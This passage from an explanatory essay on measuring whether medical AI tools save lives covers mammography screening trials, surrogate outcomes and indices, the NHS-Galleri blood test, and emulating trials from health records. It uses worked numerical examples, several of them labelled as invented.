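The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the trial's power) of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.00176 and 0.00155, the numerator is about 0.026 and the squared difference about 0.000000044, so n is roughly 590,000 women per group, eleven times as many as in MASAI. Norway's national programme screens about 250,000 women a year (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*), so a trial that included all of them would need nearly five years to recruit both groups.

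### When survival improves and nobody lives longer

It may seem easier to compare how long women live after diagnosis, but screening can lengthen that time without postponing a single death.

Suppose a woman's tumour would be diagnosed from symptoms at 67 and kill her at 70, three years after diagnosis. A program finds the tumour at 63, but treatment doesn't help and she still dies at 70. She now survives seven years after diagnosis. The four years between the earlier diagnosis and the one she would have had from symptoms are called the lead time.

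Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours are detectable for longer. In an invented population, 100 fast and 100 slow tumours become visible on mammograms each year. The fast ones cause symptoms after six months and the slow ones after four years, so 50 fast and 400 slow tumours are detectable by screening on any given day. If 60 per cent of women with fast tumours and 10 per cent with slow ones die of the disease regardless of when it is found, then 16 per cent of the women diagnosed in a first round of screening will die of it, compared with 35 per cent of women diagnosed without screening.

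Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which screening detects a disease that would never have harmed the patient. If doctors diagnose cancer in 100 women and 30 of them die within ten years, ten-year survival is 70 per cent. If a more sensitive program also detects harmless cancers in 50 other women, 120 of 150 survive, which is 80 per cent. The same 30 women die, and the 50 others are treated unnecessarily.

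The remedy is to count deaths among everyone who was randomised. That count stays the same in all three examples.

MASAI's figures don't settle this question. Adding the cancers found at screening to the interval cancers gives 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of tumours, and a gap of 65 is more than twice what chance typically produces. The extra cancers are therefore mostly tumours that would otherwise have been found later or not at all.

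Detecting the extra cancers at screening was probably useful in some cases and not in others, but nobody yet knows the proportion. The European panel considers the extra detection a benefit because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but overdiagnosed cancers would also be small and confined to the breast. The largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade (100 in the AI group against 67 in the control group). However, the AI group also had more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 against 6), and no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the ones most likely to be harmless.

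Earlier screening technologies have had disappointing results. Lång and colleagues report that an older generation of detection software was associated with 34 per cent more in situ cancers (a rise that could have been chance) and no matching rise in invasive ones. They also note that tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

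Later screening rounds could help show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If they were only found earlier, the control group should catch up. But if the control women also get AI-supported reading in the next round, the software will find their harmless tumours as well, and the gap will close whether or not there was overdiagnosis.

### What a trial with deaths would need

If 4 in every 1,000 women in the control group die of breast cancer within ten years, the same formula gives these group sizes.

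| True reduction in breast cancer deaths | Deaths per 1,000 with AI | Women needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 88,000 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 370,000 |
| 5% | 3.8 | 1.5 million |

Even the first row requires a larger trial than MASAI, and a 20 per cent reduction is very optimistic when two radiologists already read each control woman's mammograms. If women in the AI group have AI-supported reading only once and then get the same care as the control group, the true effect could be smaller than any in the table.

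Deaths from all causes would be a fairer outcome, since doctors sometimes record the wrong cause, and a woman may die of complications from treatment she didn't need. But if 50 in 1,000 women die of any cause over the ten years, a trial would need 4.6 million women per group to detect the same reduction of 0.4 deaths per 1,000 as in the second row. Researchers therefore count interval cancers instead, or late-stage cancers, as in the NHS-Galleri trial of a blood test.

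### Heart traces and deaths within 90 days

Deaths are much easier to study when they are common and happen soon. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a network that predicts a hospital patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The trial included 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. Physicians received a report on each patient in the intervention group, and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of these patients had died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95 per cent interval 0.70 to 0.99).

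This is about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, a large effect for a warning message. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol had just reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI, none of which had deaths as the main outcome. The trial randomised individual patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review. It had only 39 physicians, so randomising them instead would have greatly reduced its statistical power.

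Lin and colleagues say they can't fully explain how the alert reduced deaths, though high-risk patients in the intervention group did get more intensive care. The trial compared the alert only with no alert, and the network's score was correlated with age, heart rate and a simple bedside warning score. A warning based on those three measures alone might have saved as many people. A third group with such a warning would have shown whether the opaque model added any benefit.

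There are other reasons to repeat the trial. The confidence interval for the main result only just excludes no effect. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4 to 0.2 per cent, which is too large a fall to accept without confirmation. If about a tenth of patients were high-risk, as Lin and colleagues suggest, deaths in this group fell from roughly 19 to 2. Many of the researchers may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the network.

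*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a similar trial that found almost no difference in deaths. The network looked for hearts that pump weakly, a condition doctors confirm with an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. Within 30 days, 4.3 per cent of patients died with the network and 4.5 per cent without it (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17). Doctors ordered echocardiograms for 17 per cent of patients in both groups, so the network's reports don't seem to have led to more tests, which may explain why they didn't reduce deaths.

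### New versions and shrinking control groups

A ten-year trial will probably outlast the software it tests. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. Hospitals could use version 2.1 from December 2024, more than a year before the interval-cancer results came out.

Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. Of 200 interval cancers, the old version gave the top score to 90 and the new version to 89, but 23 had moved up to the top score and 24 had moved down from it. Under MASAI's rules, the 23 women would gain a second reader and the 24 would lose one. The overall figures don't show these changes, and nobody can assume that MASAI's result applies unchanged to the new version.

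Researchers can freeze the model version for the whole trial, which gives a clear result, but that version may be obsolete by the end. They can also allow updates and test the policy of using whatever version is current, in which case the result is an average over several versions. Lång and colleagues froze the version but stored the mammograms, so that they can run later versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This takes few resources and is worth doing, though it can't show how radiologists would have reacted to the new scores.

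Doctors may also use the model for some patients in the control group. If they use it for 30 per cent of them, the difference between the groups shrinks to about 70 per cent of its true size, and the trial needs about twice as many patients to detect it (1/0.7² ≈ 2). Dropping the control patients for whom the model was used would be worse, because doctors may have chosen them for being unusually ill or well.

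Hernström and colleagues mention other randomised trials of AI in mammography, being planned or just starting in 2025, that divide the reading differently. In January 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported that MASAI was still the only such trial with results. Lång told Lund University that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening and that she expects more to follow, which will leave fewer women for the control group of any longer trial.

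## Estimating the final outcome from early measurements

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for the final outcome, as interval cancers did for deaths in MASAI. Researchers can also use surrogates to estimate how many people will die.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that a surrogate should meet. Once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment she had should tell you nothing more about her final outcome. If Y is the final outcome, W the treatment and S the surrogate, then

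P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

A surrogate can predict the outcome and still fail Prentice's condition. Suppose patients with smaller tumours live longer, and a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart. Among patients with tumours of the same size, those who took the drug will die more often, so tumour size fails the condition.

A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the final outcome. Their method needs two datasets. A trial supplies the treatment and the early measurements, and a set of older records supplies the early measurements and the final outcome. For a person with early measurements s and background characteristics x, such as age, the surrogate index is

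index(s, x) = average final outcome in the records among people with the same s and x

The researcher calculates the index for everyone in the trial. If treatment was randomised, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group. This estimate is correct under three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | How a screening trial could break it |
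|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Nothing apart from the recorded background influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare | Radiologists choose which patients get the software |
| Surrogacy | The whole effect passes through the early measurements, and no hidden cause links those measurements to the final outcome | Extra biopsies cause fatal complications, which the cancer's stage doesn't reflect |
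| Comparability | People with the same early measurements and background fare equally well on average in both datasets | Drugs for late-stage cancer have improved since the records began |

Randomisation satisfies the first assumption. The two datasets can't be used to test the others, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome. Comparability is especially worrying with slow diseases, because the records have to be old.

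### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California whose long-term effect was already known. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate that effect from the first few quarters of Riverside data, without using the later results. Data on 13,725 people in three other places served as the older records.

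They compared the index with simple extrapolation, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue. The table gives both estimates in percentage points.

| Quarters of follow-up | Simple extrapolation | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the index's estimate was nearly right, while extrapolation gave almost double the true effect. The programme got people into work quickly, but the control group gradually caught up. The index accounted for this because the older records showed how weakly having a job in the first year predicted having one in the eighth.

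However, the index in the first row, which used one quarter of data, gave 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3, so the usual 95 per cent interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.7 and missed the true effect by a wide margin. The standard error covers chance variation but not the possibility that the assumptions are false. A researcher who didn't know the true effect might also have stopped after three quarters and reported 4.2. Athey and colleagues therefore want a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that people can choose their early measurements before they see the estimate.

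Because the researchers had the full data, they could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy held fairly well from about the fifth quarter, but comparability failed. With six quarters of data, people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The index still came close, perhaps because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers the treated and control averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A gap that varied with the early measurements would have biased the estimate.

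Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so most of the index's apparent precision came from that assumption.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed the same experiment and found that an index came closer to the true effect when it used more quarters and more kinds of measurement. This supports using several surrogates, but the evidence comes from the same programme. Job training is also an easy case because the first six quarters of employment make up a sixth of the nine-year average being estimated, whereas a cancer's stage is not part of the outcome when that outcome is survival at ten years.

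### A thousand cancers

In an invented example, doctors in a region diagnose 40 per cent of cancers at a late stage. In the older records, 60 per cent of patients with late-stage cancer die within ten years, compared with 15 per cent of those with early-stage cancer. The index predicts that 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 15 = 33 per cent of patients will die within ten years. With a new AI tool, only 30 per cent of cancers are late-stage at diagnosis, and the prediction falls to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 15 = 28.5 per cent.

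The tool could have produced that change in at least three ways.

| | No tool | Finds 100 cancers earlier, and treatment works better | Finds 100 cancers earlier, but treatment works no better | Adds 333 harmless early cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage cancers | 400 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| Early-stage cancers | 600 | 700 | 700 | 933 |
| Late-stage share | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share the index predicts will die | 33% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
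| People who die | 330 | 285 | 330 | 330 |

The index gives the same prediction for all three tools, but only one of them prevents any deaths. In the last column, overdiagnosis has increased the number of cancers diagnosed without changing who dies. This lowers the share of diagnosed patients who die to 24.8 per cent, even lower than the index predicted, so someone who checked the prediction against case records might conclude that the tool had done better than expected.

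Prentice's condition fails in the last two columns because each tool changes which patients are counted as having early-stage cancer. Without either tool, 15 per cent of patients with early-stage cancer die. The figure is under 10 per cent with the tool that also detects harmless cancers, and about 21 per cent with the tool that finds cancers earlier without benefiting patients.

If we count late-stage cancers among everyone randomised, instead of calculating their share of all cancers, we can identify the tool that detects extra harmless cancers, because the count stays at 400. But we can't use the count to distinguish the tool that finds 100 cancers earlier to no benefit from the useful tool, and can only do so by comparing deaths.

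### Better measurements and more deaths

A treatment can also improve the surrogate but make the final outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In the best-known case, patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats in order to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which reported in 1991, compared drugs of this kind with a placebo and found more deaths among the patients who took the drugs. According to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026), the mistake had by then caused thousands of deaths.

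The usual explanation is that the drugs themselves could trigger dangerous heart rhythms, a harm that the count of ordinary irregular beats didn't reflect. But the paradox can occur even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes how this could happen at a streaming service. A change to the service makes loyal customers watch much more and customers who were close to leaving watch slightly less, so average viewing and cancellations both rise.

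In an invented medical example, 1,000 patients take a drug. Half are sturdy and half are frail. The drug lowers a harmful blood marker by 10 points in the sturdy patients, but the marker doesn't affect their death rate, which stays at 2 per cent. In the frail patients, the drug raises the marker by 2 points. Each point adds 2 percentage points to their risk of death, so their death rate rises from 20 to 24 per cent. Across all the patients, the average marker falls by 4 points, but deaths rise from 110 to 130.

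Surrogates have also led to good decisions. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, mention the diabetes drug Jardiance, which American regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. They give aducanumab as an example of failure because it reduced plaque in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease but, they say, had no effect on how patients fared. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, say that two large trials of aducanumab had conflicting results, which seems a fairer summary of the evidence regulators had.

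Hsiao and Parast try to estimate how likely the paradox is in a new trial that has measured only the surrogate. They start with several completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. In each trial, they fit one curve for the treated group and one for the control group, showing the average final outcome at each value of the surrogate. They estimate how much these curves differ from trial to trial, then generate, say, 500 pairs of new curves that vary by about the same amount. They use each pair to predict the final outcomes in the new trial. If the treatment is harmful in 40 of the 500 predictions, the estimated probability of the paradox is 8 per cent. They call this the "resilience probability", which is confusing because a higher value means the paradox is more likely.

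The 2025 version needs only one completed trial, but the researcher must decide how far the new curves may depart from the old ones. With several trials, the researcher can estimate this from the data. In both versions, the answer depends on whether the new treatment resembles the old ones. If none of the earlier trials had tested a drug that triggers dangerous rhythms, their curves would have given little warning about the heart drugs. Nobody can do the calculation for AI-supported mammography yet, because it requires several completed trials with data on deaths.

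### Hidden common causes

The surrogacy assumption has two parts, and Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, show how to drop one of them. Suppose that people who care about their health exercise more and also live longer, partly because they smoke less and see a doctor sooner. In the older records, exercise will be associated with a larger gain in survival than it causes. If an app persuades careless people to exercise, the ordinary index will predict their survival as if they had the other good habits too, and so overstate the app's benefit.

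If the records showed how much each person cared about their health, researchers could adjust for it. They usually don't, so Hung and Chen use two indirect measurements, or proxies. One could be dental check-ups before the trial, since they reflect how careful a person is and neither the app nor the exercise could have affected them. The other could be a questionnaire about attitudes to health, as long as the answers are unrelated to survival once carefulness and exercise are accounted for. Adjusting for the check-ups alone would remove only part of the bias, because some careful people skip the dentist. The questionnaire helps researchers estimate how much of the variation in check-ups comes from carefulness and how much is noise.

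In the notation used for these methods, W is now the proxy like the check-ups and Z the one like the questionnaire. The researcher looks for a function h that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

in the older records, where E means the average and X is the background. She then uses h in place of the ordinary index and compares its average in the treated and control groups of the trial. Hung and Chen report that on data from Job Corps, an American training programme, this came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased.

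The method still assumes that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. Hung and Chen can't relax this assumption because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome, so they couldn't detect a direct effect in either. They also still assume that the link between the early measurements and the final outcome is the same in both datasets, but only among people who are alike in the hidden cause as well.

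In cancer screening, an obvious hidden cause is how fast a tumour grows, which is the source of length bias. Proxies for growth rate would be hard to find, because the best information about a tumour comes from a biopsy, which people without a diagnosis haven't had. No proxy would help if a new tool finds harmless tumours that older methods always missed, because the records contain no diagnosed patients of that kind, and a researcher can't learn from them what happens to such patients.

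Bibaut and colleagues at Netflix instead use many past experiments that randomised people and followed them up. Among ordinary customers, those with plenty of free time watch more and also stay subscribed, so viewing seems to affect renewals more than it does. But in each experiment, randomisation gives both groups about the same amount of free time. If changes that raised viewing by an hour a week typically raised renewals by one percentage point, that is better evidence of the effect of an extra hour than a comparison of ordinary customers. The method needs a large collection of past experiments, which a hospital doesn't have.

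### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri is a blood test that looks for chemical patterns on fragments of DNA from tumours. A machine-learned program decides whether the patterns suggest cancer and in which organ it probably started. The NHS-Galleri trial, in England, tested whether adding Galleri to ordinary screening would reduce the number of late-stage cancers. It enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77, who gave blood three times, a year apart. According to L'Unione Sarda's *Prelievo e test multicancro, la verifica invita alla prudenza*, the laboratory tested the blood of 71,122 participants and stored the samples of the other 71,128 untested.

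The trial's main outcome was the number of people diagnosed with stage III or IV cancer of twelve types chosen in advance. *Καρκίνος*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports 706 in the tested group and 688 in the control group. The ratio is 1.03, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.92 to 1.14 by the usual formula. So the test didn't reduce late-stage cancer by this measure, and a reduction of more than about 8 per cent is unlikely.

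Diagnoses of stage IV cancer, which has spread to distant organs, fell by 14 per cent. According to the NHS-Galleri website, the fall among the twelve cancers was 9 per cent in the first round, 22 per cent in the second and 26 per cent in the third. Stage I and II diagnoses rose by 16 per cent. Stage III diagnoses also rose, mostly in the first round.

GRAIL (2026), the company that makes the test, argues that some cancers moved from stage IV to stage III, which leaves the combined count unchanged even if it helps the patient. It also argues that the test found many cancers early, while the matching cancers in the control group had not yet been diagnosed. Both explanations are plausible, but GRAIL has a great deal to gain and offered them after the trial had missed its goal. The researchers can check the second explanation when they repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data, as they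 plan to do. If it is right, the control group should by then have more late-stage cancers than the tested group.

The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 3,637 cancers of all types in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Screening found 883 more cancers in the tested group than in the control group (1,173 versus 290), but 646 fewer were found in other ways, for example after symptoms. That leaves 237 extra cancers in the tested group, which either haven't yet appeared in the control group or never will.

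It matters a lot which of these is true. In the table below, the late-stage totals and the percentage changes in stage IV and early-stage cancers match the trial, but the death rates and the split between stages are invented.

| Stage | Control group | Tested group | Die within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| I or II | 500 | 580 | 15% |
| III | 288 | 362 | 50% |
| IV | 400 | 344 | 80% |
| Deaths the index predicts | 539 | 543 | |

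The index predicts slightly more deaths in the tested group, despite 14 per cent fewer stage IV cancers, because that group has 98 more cancers in total and the index assigns each one some risk of death. If another 98 cancers are later diagnosed in the control group, and 60 per cent of those patients die, the control group's deaths would rise to about 598 and the test would have prevented about 55. If the 98 extra cancers in the tested group were harmless, the test would have little or no benefit, and the fall in stage IV diagnoses is compatible with either case.

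Past screening trials that counted both late-stage cancers and deaths could help show how large a fall in late-stage cancer has to be before a fall in deaths becomes likely. Hsiao and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, the surrogate threshold effect, which is estimated by comparing how much each outcome fell in each trial. But it would have to be estimated separately for different cancers, because earlier treatment helps much more with some than with others. Many of the cancers Galleri looks for have no established screening test, so there is little past data to use.

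According to NHS-Galleri, the researchers will look at cancer deaths "in a few years time". Until then, the decision depends on how much weight to give the stage IV result. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, reports that the editorial published with the main results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described the test as not ready for population-wide screening. That seems right, because stage IV was a secondary outcome and a health service that began screening everyone now would find it hard to stop if cancer deaths turned out equal in the two trial groups.

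Some effects of the trial don't show up in any participant's cancer stage. VIDAL's *L'essai britannique sur un dépistage multicancer par biopsie liquide* describes a study by Sean Mann and colleagues at the research institute RAND of how long people with suspected cancer waited for an answer. In the first six months, the share who waited more than 28 days rose from 28.6 to 29.6 per cent in the eight regions that took part, while it fell to 26.3 per cent in the other 13. The gap widened over the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after a year. Waits probably grew in the participating regions because people with positive blood tests also needed scans and appointments. If the delays harmed anyone, even comparing deaths between the trial's two groups could miss the harm, because the control group waited in the same queues.

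### Fifteen online platforms

Online companies have far more experience than hospitals in predicting long-term effects from short trials. The largest run from 10,000 to over 100,000 randomised experiments a year. Most last a few weeks, but the companies care about whether people still use the service months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities compared what they had learned.

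They largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-term version of the long-term outcome, and were wary of elaborate indices that nobody can explain to decision-makers. This concern applies to hospitals too, because a hospital that uses a neural network to calculate the surrogate index has a second opaque model to audit.

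Two experiments at Facebook were exceptions, with early results that pointed the opposite way from later ones. In one, Facebook switched off some of the filters that demote clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In the other, Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, and they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. In both cases, the early measurement responded to something other than what it was supposed to stand for, as when people click on clickbait without liking the site any better.

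The workshop's reassuring findings don't apply very well to medicine, where the final outcome can come much later than the early measurement. Two months is only about four times as long as two weeks, but ten years is 120 times as long as one month. The platforms' favourite surrogate, a short-term version of the final outcome, also has no good equivalent in screening. If the outcome is deaths over ten years, the surrogate would be deaths in the first year, which are too few to be useful. This surrogate works better when deaths occur soon, as in the Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts.

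Getting the sign of an effect right is also a low standard for a medical decision. In the job-training experiment, simple extrapolation got the sign right but gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect. If a screening tool causes a known number of unnecessary operations, a health service needs to know whether it prevents ten deaths or five. Mistakes are harder to reverse in medicine than on an online platform, because a patient who missed her treatment may not get another chance.

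The experts' doubts apply more strongly to medicine, because they concern companies that can run thousands of short experiments. The experts expected hidden common causes to bias indices built from ordinary user records. They pointed to a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, which showed that a range of methods for estimating long-term effects without randomisation were often wrong and sometimes got the sign wrong. Indices built from past experiments are better, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to build them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

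A surrogate index is still useful for deciding which tools deserve a long trial and what to do while it runs. Liu, Levis and colleagues propose a way to use surrogates without relying on them completely. As final outcomes come in, their method compares estimates that assume surrogacy with one that doesn't, and chooses the one that seems to have the smallest total error from bias and chance. The method needs some patients whose final outcome is known. A health service that adopts a tool based on an index should therefore publish the number of deaths it expects the tool to prevent, and keep following everyone in the trial until it can check that number.

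## Estimating the effect of past decisions from health records

Hospitals have often used a model for years before anyone asks how it affected their patients. It is then too late to randomise those patients, and an investigator has only records of each patient's score, the doctor's decision and whether the patient died. She can still learn a lot if she describes the trial she would have liked to run and analyses the records as if they came from it. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation.

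### Imitating a trial

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two steps. The investigator first designs the trial in detail, using only information that the records contain, and then finds a counterpart in the records for each part of the trial. The table does this for the invented question of whether patients with a lung nodule live longer if they have a biopsy soon after the scan.

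| Part of the trial | The trial she would like to run | What she does with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Smokers aged 50 to 75 with a new nodule and no earlier biopsy | Applies the same criteria, using only what the hospital knew on the day of the scan |
| Decisions compared | A biopsy within six months, or no biopsy | Looks up the date of any biopsy |
| Assignment | A coin toss | Adjusts for whatever influenced the decision, such as the model's score and the size of the nodule |
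| Time zero | The day of the coin toss | The day the radiologist read the scan |
| Follow-up | Ten years from time zero | The same, using a death registry |
| Outcome | Death from any cause | The same |
| Analysis | Compares the groups as assigned | Compares the two decisions after the adjustment |

Investigators most often go wrong in setting time zero, the date follow-up starts. In a trial, a patient becomes eligible, joins a group and starts follow-up on almost the same day. With health records, investigators have to choose these dates themselves, and the dates may not match. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75 per cent had at least one avoidable bias caused by mismatched dates.

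In a well-known example, one study compared women who were already taking hormone therapy with women who weren't, and the hormones seemed to protect against heart disease. A later randomised trial found that they increased the risk. Women who had developed heart disease soon after starting hormones were less likely to be in the first study, so the hormone users in it looked healthier than they should have. Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the same data, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who hadn't, and found an increase in risk similar to the trial's. A hospital would make the same mistake as the first study if it compared people who had been in AI-supported screening for five years with newcomers, because anyone who died in those five years would be missing from the first group.

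TARGET, a reporting guideline published in 2025, has a 21-item checklist. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, it requires researchers to describe each part of their target trial and how they imitated it, and encourages them to state the assumptions behind their conclusions. *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that the journal PLOS Medicine now asks for this in new submissions. A checklist makes a badly chosen time zero easier to spot, but researchers can report every item correctly and still have groups that were never comparable. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* explains that TARGET covers only imitations of trials that randomise individual patients, so it wasn't written for a comparison of hospitals that adopted a model at different times.

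### Immortal time

Hansford and colleagues describe a study of surgery for lung cancer in elderly people. Surgery rarely happens on the day of diagnosis, so the study compared surgery within six months with no surgery. If an investigator puts everyone who had surgery in one group and starts follow-up at diagnosis, nobody in that group can have died before the operation, because anyone who died while waiting is counted in the no-surgery group. Epidemiologists call the wait for surgery immortal time.

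In an invented example, a clinic plans biopsies for 500 of its 1,000 patients, all six months after the scan, and the biopsies have no effect on survival. In each group of 500, 50 patients die in the first six months and 90 die later, a death rate of 28 per cent. But 50 patients die before their planned biopsy, so the investigator counts them with the patients who had none planned.

| | Had a biopsy | Did not |
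|---|---|---|
| Patients | 450 | 550 |
| Deaths | 90 | 190 |
| Share who died | 20% | 34.5% |

A useless biopsy now seems to prevent many deaths, and errors in real studies can be just as large. Hansford and colleagues describe an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, as if the treatment had nearly halved the rate of the outcome. When the researchers properly imitated an existing trial, they got 1.12 (95 per cent interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with that trial's result.

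The investigator can't move the 50 patients back, because records rarely show what a doctor was planning. One solution is to copy every patient's record and put one copy in each group. A patient who dies in the second month counts as a death in both groups, because her record up to then fits either decision. If a patient's record stops fitting one of the decisions, the investigator stops following the copy in that group and gives more weight to similar copies that remain there.

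In the example, the biopsy group starts with 1,000 copies, and 100 of them die in the first six months. Of the other 900, only 450 have a biopsy, so each of these counts double and their 90 deaths become 180. That makes 280 deaths in 1,000, or 28 per cent, and the same calculation gives 28 per cent for the group without a biopsy. Doubling is right only because the 450 who had a biopsy were like the 450 who did not. If doctors had chosen the sicker patients for biopsy, the weights would have to account for that.

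### Adjusting for how ill patients were

Even with the right dates, confounding can bias the comparison. In an invented example, doctors refer most of their severely ill patients to a specialist but few of the mildly ill ones, then follow everyone for ten years.

| | Referred | Not referred |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 300 patients, 120 deaths (40%) | 100 patients, 50 deaths (50%) |
| Mild | 100 patients, 10 deaths (10%) | 500 patients, 75 deaths (15%) |
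| Everyone | 400 patients, 130 deaths (32.5%) | 600 patients, 125 deaths (20.8%) |

The bottom row makes referral look harmful. The investigator can correct this by standardisation, which means applying each death rate for severe cases to all 400 severe patients and each rate for mild cases to all 600 mild patients.

If doctors referred everyone: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

If doctors referred no one: 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15% = 29%

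Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. It counts each patient as 1 divided by the probability of the decision she got. Doctors referred three in four severe patients and one in six mild patients, so each referred severe patient counts as 1.33 patients and each referred mild patient counts as 6. The 400 referred patients then represent 1,000, with 160 deaths among severe patients and 60 among mild ones, or 220 in total. With dozens of variables instead of one, investigators use a statistical model to estimate the probability of referral, known as the propensity score. They can use it to calculate weights or, as Ganguly and colleagues describe, to match each treated patient with a similar untreated one.

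The difference of 7 percentage points compares referring everyone with referring no one, but the doctors referred only some patients. To estimate the effect of their decisions, one can apply the same rates to each group separately. Without referral, 165 of the 400 referred patients would have died instead of 130, so referral prevented 35 deaths. Of the 600 patients whom doctors didn't refer, 125 died, and 90 would have died with a referral, so referring them would have prevented another 35 deaths. An inquiry would probably want this second figure.

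All of this assumes that, among equally severe patients, nothing else affected both referral and survival. For instance, doctors may have preferred to refer patients who looked strong enough for an operation, and this might not be in the records.

### AI in German mammography screening

PRAIM, the German screening study that did not randomise women, shows how much weighting can change a result. Its 119 radiologists could choose, for each mammogram, whether to use a viewer with AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted the report from that viewer (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

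The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal, and radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some used the AI viewer for the mammograms tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the AI group had easier mammograms, with 59.4 per cent tagged normal compared with 53.3 per cent in the control group.

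Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit while they were collecting data and changed their analysis. They estimated each mammogram's probability of being in the AI group from its tag and the set of radiologists who read it. They then used overlap weighting, which weights each mammogram by its probability of having been in the other group. If a pair of radiologists uses AI for 95 per cent of the mammograms with a certain tag, each of their readings with AI gets a weight of 0.05 and each reading without AI gets 0.95. Inverse probability weighting would give each reading without AI a weight of 20. Overlap weighting thus keeps a few unusual readings from dominating the result, which then mainly describes radiologists who often used both viewers.

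| Per 1,000 women | With AI, unweighted | Without AI, unweighted | With AI, weighted | Without AI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

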